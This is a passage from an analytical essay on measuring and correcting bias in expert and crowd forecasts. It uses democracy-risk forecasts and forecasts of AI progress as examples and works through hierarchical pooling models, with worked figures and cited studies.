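Bright Line Watch, which surveys American political scientists about the state of US democracy, is an opposite example. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked the experts' forecasts of 69 events that would be bad for democracy, such as deadly violence over an election result, with about 254 forecasts per event. The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, and 22% of them happened. Placing the whole distribution about 0.65 standard deviations too high on a typical question would produce that gap. This shift is nearly twice the 0.34 estimated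 for the superforecasters at ρ = 0.7 with a prior standard deviation of 0.5.

Little fitted a smooth curve that converts the experts' median probability for an event into how often such events had happened. The correction reduced the average squared error of the medians from 0.17 to 0.10, where always saying 50% would give 0.25. The experts' errors were concentrated in the middle of the scale. Only one of the 40 events with a median below 50% happened, while 13 of the 16 with a median above 75% did. So the curve lowers middling forecasts a lot and barely changes the very high ones. Subtracting the average error of 23 points from every forecast would have made the ones that were already good worse.

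The improvement may be overstated, since he seems to have fitted the curve and scored it on the same events. He also concedes that the outcomes are almost certainly correlated, which made it hard to put a confidence interval on the gap, but he relies on its size and its consistency across four survey waves. A rough calculation supports him. The forecasts implied about 31 events and about 15 occurred, a shortfall of nearly 4 standard deviations if the events were independent. If we assume a correlation of 0.1 within each wave and none between waves, the shortfall is still about 2.4 standard deviations. If the same correlation held across all 69 events, it would be only 1.4. Having separate waves therefore matters more than having many experts or events, and the same is true for AI.

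Bright Line Watch has since applied the correction to forecasts about President Trump's second term, which is a harder test because the period is new. *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump’s America*, its report on a September 2025 survey, lowers the experts' probability that the government would suspend habeas corpus (the right to challenge a detention in court) from 50% to 14%, and their probability that the president would invoke the Insurrection Act from 65% to 30%. The corrected probabilities were lower than those of Metaculus forecasters on six of ten events. The widest gap was on whether senior Justice Department officials would override normal procedures to pursue a critic or opponent of the president. Metaculus forecasters said 67% and the corrected expert figure was 41%, which corresponds to about 70% before correction.

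That event happened, and so did another on the list, an attempt to revoke a naturalised American's citizenship over later conduct, which the corrected forecast had put at 53%. On both, the experts' original, more pessimistic forecasts were closer to the truth than the corrected ones. According to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), 11 of the 37 events it tracked for 2025–26 had occurred by August 2026. But these questions have the early-arrival problem described earlier, so we can't yet credit the correction for the events that don't happen. If the correction does turn out to overshoot, it may be because a bias measured under one government did not carry over to the next.

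Bright Line Watch still corrects its experts' forecasts of whether an event will occur. In July 2026 it also asked them how likely each attempt to weaken democracy would be to succeed if someone made it. It suspected those answers were also too pessimistic, but published them uncorrected because it had no past forecasts of that kind to calibrate against.

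## Modelling bias across subjects, forecasters and periods

The estimate of 0.34 for the superforecasters' bias assumes that biases vary among forecaster groups with a standard deviation of 0.5. If many groups had forecast many subjects over many years, we could estimate that spread from the data with a hierarchical model. The model treats the biases for different subjects, or for different kinds of forecaster, as draws from a common distribution. It estimates the distribution and the individual biases together, pulling each bias estimate toward the average, more strongly if the biases appear to be similar.

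### One level at a time

The simplest model gives every AI forecast the same bias b, so each standardised miss is b + s + u. In the Metaculus tournament, however, the same crowd underestimated test scores and overestimated computing and paper counts, which makes a single bias hard to believe.

The next step lets each subject have its own bias, β + c, where β is the overall bias and c is that subject's difference from it. Test scores and computing, for example, each have their own value of c. The values of c average zero and have an unknown standard deviation, τ_c.

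The model includes groups of forecasters in the same way, where g is the difference between a group's bias and that of forecasters in general. Giving each group a single value of g can account for the domain experts' higher forecasts on both climate technology and AI in the 2022 tournament.

Adding a shared surprise for each period and an error for each question gives the full model:

b = β + c + g

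standardised miss = β + c + g + s + u

The standard deviations in the table are all assumed. The first three variances add up to 0.25, the prior variance in the running example, and the last two give the example's error correlation of 0.7.

| Term | Standard deviation (assumed) | Variance | What a larger value would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| β, overall bias | 0.30 | 0.09 | forecasters may be far off about AI as a whole |
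| c, subject | 0.35 | 0.12 | a bias on one subject tells us little about the next |
| g, forecaster group | 0.20 | 0.04 | it matters a lot whom you ask |
| s, period | 0.84 | 0.70 | whole periods run fast or slow |
| u, question | 0.55 | 0.30 | each question goes its own way |

Two misses by the same group on the same subject, but in different periods, share β, c and g, so their correlation is 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2. This weak correlation between periods is the only evidence of a lasting bias in the data.

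The model can also handle overlapping periods if it has one surprise for each calendar year. A forecast's s is then the sum of the yearly surprises between the forecast and the outcome. The 2021 contest crowd's forecasts for June 2022 and June 2023 would share the first year's surprise, so an analyst would not count it twice.

### Pooling four categories

Suppose a crowd's average standardised miss is +0.8 on test scores, −0.7 on computing, −0.6 on paper counts and −0.2 on economic indicators. These numbers are invented, but their signs follow the Metaculus pattern. Each average has a standard error of 0.4, about what six unrelated questions would give.

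Complete pooling assumes that all four categories have the same bias. The best estimate is then the overall average, −0.18, with a standard error of 0.2, which is consistent with no bias. Correcting for it would lower the crowd's test-score forecasts, which were already too low. Prieto assumed the same when testing all 69 questions together.

A no-pooling model estimates each category's bias from its own questions only, as Prieto did when he compared category averages. Its estimate for test scores is +0.8. But the category with the largest miss has probably had some luck in that direction, and this method treats all of that luck as bias.

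Partial pooling lies between the two:

estimate = overall average + w × (category average − overall average)

The weight w is τ_c² / (τ_c² + 0.4²), where τ_c is the standard deviation of bias across categories. This is the formula used earlier for shrinkage toward zero, but here the estimate shrinks toward the average of the categories. If τ_c is 0.3, w is 0.36 and the estimate for test scores is −0.18 + 0.36 × 0.98, or about +0.18. If τ_c is 0.8, w is 0.8 and the estimate is about +0.61.

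| Category | No pooling | Partial, τ_c = 0.8 | Partial, τ_c = 0.3 | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | +0.80 | +0.61 | +0.18 | −0.18 |
| Computing | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.36 | −0.18 |
| Paper counts | −0.60 | −0.52 | −0.33 | −0.18 |
| Economic indicators | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.18 |

If τ_c is 0.8, there is about a 95% chance that the crowd really does underpredict test scores, and the correction to a new test-score forecast with a standard deviation of 15 points is about 9 points upwards. If τ_c is 0.3, the chance is about 73% and the correction is about 3 points upwards.

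The formula lets the number of machine-learning papers affect an estimate about test scores because it assumes that nobody could have told in advance which categories would have the higher biases. That is doubtful here, since test scores measure what AI systems can do and the other three categories measure hardware, attention and money. Someone who finds the difference important can drop the other three and shrink the test-score average toward zero, which gives +0.29 instead of +0.18 with the same standard deviation of 0.3. Alternatively, the model can include a term for whether a question measures ability, but four categories, only one of which measures ability, are far too few to estimate that term.

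### How little four categories reveal

The four averages have a variance of 0.47. Their standard errors account for 0.16 of it, which leaves 0.31 for real differences between categories, or a standard deviation τ_c of 0.56. With that value the test-score estimate is +0.47. But a variance calculated from four numbers is very imprecise, and the 95% interval for τ_c runs from 0 to about 2.5. The four averages are only 1.2 times as probable if τ_c is 0.8 as if it is 0.3, so they aren't enough to choose between the two estimates.

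The analyst therefore needs a prior for τ_c too. One common choice is half of a bell curve, starting at zero. If its scale is 0.25, τ_c has about a two-thirds chance of being below 0.25, and averaging over all values of τ_c gives a test-score estimate of +0.11. If the scale is 1, the estimate is +0.44. The estimate changes fourfold depending on the analyst's opinion about how much biases vary between subjects, a question few people would have thought about beforehand.

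Surprises that affect only one subject, such as the jump in graphics-chip prices, reduce the test-score estimate. If each subject has its own surprise in each period, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate falls from +0.18 to zero when τ_c is 0.3, and from +0.61 to +0.42 when it is 0.8. A surprise common to all four categories would instead make the overall average much less certain.

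### A subject nobody has forecast before

Suppose a funder now wants forecasts of how well AI systems can run experiments in a biology laboratory, and nobody has ever scored forecasts on that subject. The best guess for the bias is the overall average, −0.18. Its uncertainty has two parts. We don't know the overall average exactly, and the new subject will differ from the average by an unknown amount:

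variance for a new subject = variance of the overall average + τ_c²

If τ_c is 0.8, the overall average has a standard error of 0.45 and the new subject's bias has a standard deviation of 0.92. If τ_c is 0.3, the figures are 0.25 and 0.39. Scoring more subjects shrinks the standard error but not τ_c. With 100 subjects and a τ_c of 0.8, the standard error would be 0.09, but the next subject's bias would still have a standard deviation of 0.8.

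If the laboratory forecasts have a stated standard deviation of 15 points, their median should move by only about 3 points. The standard deviation should increase to 16 points if τ_c is 0.3 and to 20 if it is 0.8. If the new subject were another written test, it would be better to include it in the test-score category and use that category's estimate.

These figures treat τ_c as known. *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs* (Zurovac, Cook and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula with an estimated spread, and replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one when there are few data. For four categories, the multiplier would be about 3.2. With τ_c at its best-fitting value of 0.56, the 95% interval for a new subject's bias then runs from −2.3 to +1.9, which includes almost any bias someone might seriously propose.

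### Pooling the biases of study designs

Zurovac and colleagues estimated the bias of studies that judge a social programme without a randomised trial. Such studies compare participants with similar people who did not take part. The team found 39 of these comparisons for programmes that also had a trial, and treated the difference between the two results as the comparison's bias. Each comparison could have up to three strengths: a measure of the outcome from before the programme, a comparison group from the same area, and adjustment for many other facts about the people involved. Having or lacking each of these gives eight designs.

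The model pools estimates across designs in stages. If the data show clear differences between designs, it estimates each one mostly from its own cases. Otherwise, it pulls together the estimates for designs that share a strength, then for those with the same number of strengths, and finally for all eight. For designs with none of the three strengths, the average bias was −0.47 standard deviations when estimated separately and −0.10 in the pooled model. Pooling may not explain the whole gap, because the analyses also differ in other ways. For instance, the pooled model allows for occasional extreme biases.

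The two methods gave different results even for the best design, which had all three strengths. For a single outcome in a future study, the pooled model gave a 69% chance that the bias would be within 0.1 standard deviations of zero, and the separate analysis gave 99%. The average bias was close to zero in both, but the pooled model predicts a wider spread because it allows for more sources of variation between and within studies.

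Features of AI forecast questions could replace the three strengths, such as whether a question is about a test score, looks more than a year ahead, or has a low starting score. But a typical design had 11 studies, while AI forecasting has fewer than ten scored records in all, several of which overlap. Zurovac and colleagues also had overlapping data, with 39 cases drawn from only 25 trials. They left the overlap out of their model because versions that included it would not run properly. They also fixed the correlation between errors within a study at 0.8, since estimating it was impractical, and report that their conclusions did not depend on this choice.

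### Bias, information and noise

The best-known model of forecasters' biases, by Satopää and colleagues, covers yes-or-no events. It assumes that each event depends on an unseen number, the sum of everything relevant to it, and happens if that number is above zero. The number has a standard deviation of 1 across events. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of it and converts that reading into a probability. If a group's readings are too high on average, the excess is its bias. The part of a reading that varies with the true number is information, and any other variation is noise.

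The model also assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Forecasters who knew about them would correct for them, and their forecasts would look like those of unbiased people with less information. So the model can detect only the bias that remains after correction. That is the useful quantity for AI, since forecasters have had years to read about their misses.

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament that the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They chose questions that were open for at most 180 days, worded each so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, and used the forecasts made 30 days before the outcome. Each comparison between groups covered 87 to 191 questions.

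About 19% of the changes happened. Untrained individuals were biased towards expecting too much change, by 0.36 to 0.51 depending on the comparison. (Overestimates are positive in the paper, the reverse of the signed error used here.) A forecaster with a bias of 0.46 and no information or noise would give a 33% chance to events that happen 19% of the time. The superforecasters' bias was −0.09, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to +0.1. This somewhat supports a prior centred on zero for superforecasters, but the estimate comes from political and economic events a month away, and AI questions often look years ahead.

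Noise was the largest source of error. Removing it would have cut the groups' average squared error by about half, compared with about a quarter for removing bias. Even training designed to reduce bias worked mainly by reducing noise. Most of the AI record consists of crowd medians, though, and Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. A crowd median has therefore lost most of its noise but kept whatever bias the members share, so bias probably makes up a larger share of its error.

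The model assumes that events are independent. Satopää and colleagues checked this by measuring how far forecasters who gave one event a high probability also gave another a high probability. The average correlation was 0.12 over more than 1,200 pairs of events per condition. This check would not reveal a surprise that raised the chances of many events at once, because such a surprise changes the outcomes but not the forecasts. Such surprises hardly matter for a tournament that ranged from bond yields to Ebola, but they are the main problem for a set of AI test scores. Satopää and colleagues give economic forecasts as a case where events may be highly dependent, and leave dependence to future work.

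A version in which each forecaster's bias is drawn from a common distribution is also left to future work. The difficulty is in modelling the forecasters' information. Two people can't each hold more than half of all the relevant information without some overlap, and making such constraints consistent for a large group is a hard mathematical problem. An analyst who only wanted to estimate bias in AI forecasts could avoid this problem by modelling errors directly, as the equations above do, but could then no longer separate information from noise.

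*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest anyone has come to using this model on AI, though there the language models make the forecasts. The team, which includes Satopää, trained copies of one language model on resolved news questions, using a different scoring rule for each copy. All the rules reward honest probabilities, but copies with similar overall scores had different mixtures of bias, information and noise. The evaluation pooled 4,825 forecasts, five for each of 965 questions. The questions covered news events between July 2024 and January 2026, so a bias estimated from them might reflect that period rather than the language model.

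### Sorting forecasters into hidden groups

In the models so far, the analyst decides which forecasters belong together. *Bayesian Consensus* (Nagpal, Tillman and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the data to estimate how likely each forecaster is to belong to each of several hidden groups. Each group has its own noise, an offset that it adds to each forecast, and a slope, which is the fraction of any real change that its members foresee. One group is unbiased, with a slope of 1 and an offset of 0.

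The slope would be useful for AI forecasts. If a group has a slope of 0.7, its members expect a rise of 7 points when a test score rises by 10, and 28 when it rises by 40. They look nearly unbiased in slow years and badly biased in fast ones. A fixed bias b can't describe this, so a scorer who used one would treat the extra error in a fast year as a shared surprise.

Nagpal and colleagues tried the method on weekly rates of flu-like illness and on company earnings, with forecasts from almost 8,000 analysts covering 200 companies. They trained the model on earnings data from 2000 to 2011 and tested it on 2014 to 2018. It beat a simple average of the analysts' forecasts in nearly all comparisons, and by a wider margin for forecasts two years ahead than for one year ahead. Two methods that learned a single correction from past errors did well on the older data and worse on the newer. Correcting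 AI forecasts by their past errors carries the same risk.

Applying the model to AI would require a long history of named people repeatedly forecasting the same quantities. Companies report earnings every year, but AI systems often reach the top of a test's scale within a few years, as they did with MATH. The model also has no term for surprises shared across companies. Given the actual change, it treats the remaining errors as independent, so a year that upset the forecasts for most companies would count as many separate pieces of evidence.

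### Data for a model of AI forecasts

No one seems to have published a hierarchical model fitted to scored forecasts of AI progress. The closest is Prieto's regression, which compares categories without pooling them. Most of the scored records could not support a more complex model, because each covers different people in a different period, so a difference between g's can't be distinguished from a difference between s's.

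The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which began in June 2025, is the most promising source. It has 339 experts and also surveys members of the public, with new questions every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). On many questions, respondents give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile, so a scorer can calculate standardised misses. The panel's superforecasters also link it to the 2022 tournament, even if they are not all the same people.

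An analyst can estimate part of the model from this panel before any outcome is known, because the gap between two groups' forecasts is also the gap between their errors. The median expert expects AI systems to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 and the median member of the public expects 50%, so the public's signed error (outcome minus forecast) will be 25 points higher. According to Todd, AI systems have already passed both figures. Computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy made similar forecasts, which suggests that a model could treat them as a single group.

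Disagreement alone does not prove bias, however. *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) describes forecasters who disagree only because they know different things or use what they know differently. Each can be calibrated. But calibrated forecasters have the same average forecast in the long run, so if one group's forecasts average lower than another's over many unrelated questions, at least one of the two groups must be biased. The public expected slower progress than the experts on most of the panel's questions, but these questions are closely related. Most depend on how fast AI improves, and a single belief about that could explain nearly all of the gap.

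The model most needs data from more periods, which the panel will take years to supply. Monthly surveys add questions and forecasters quickly, but a year of surveys still covers only one year of AI progress.

### When the results repeat the assumptions

A critic can object that, with so few periods, a hierarchical model's results mostly reflect the analyst's assumptions. The running example supports this objection. The model attributes 24% of the superforecasters' average miss to lasting bias, 68% to the shared surprise and 7% to question-specific error. These shares depend only on the assumed variances, so they would have been the same if the average miss had been 0.5 or 3.

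Each additional round only slightly improves the estimate of how much the shared surprises vary. With four independent rounds, their true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.57 to 3.7 times the observed one. The AI record has at most four such rounds, and the share of the misses that counts as bias depends on this standard deviation.

The usual reply is that people who avoid the model also make assumptions about these quantities, without stating them. Raising every forecast by the full average miss assumes there are no shared surprises, while leaving the forecasts alone assumes there are no lasting biases. Scoring all AI questions together sets τ_c to zero, and scoring each subject separately makes it infinite. A written model at least lets two people find out which number they disagree about.

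I think the reply is right, but it justifies less than the model's users may want. An estimate of 0.34 looks like a measurement even when its author has listed every assumption, and people who quote the figure tend to leave the assumptions out. Zurovac and colleagues had far more data, and their two reasonable models still disagreed widely. For AI forecasts, it would be more honest to publish a range of estimates under several priors than a single estimate, and to leave out any level of the model, such as hidden groups of forecasters, that the data can't inform.

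Writing the model down also commits the analyst to a response before the next round's results are known. Under the running example's assumptions, a second round with an average miss of 1.4 would raise the estimated bias from 0.34 to 0.55, and one with an average miss of zero would lower it to 0.27. An analyst who would want to react more strongly to a single round should change the assumed variances before seeing the results.
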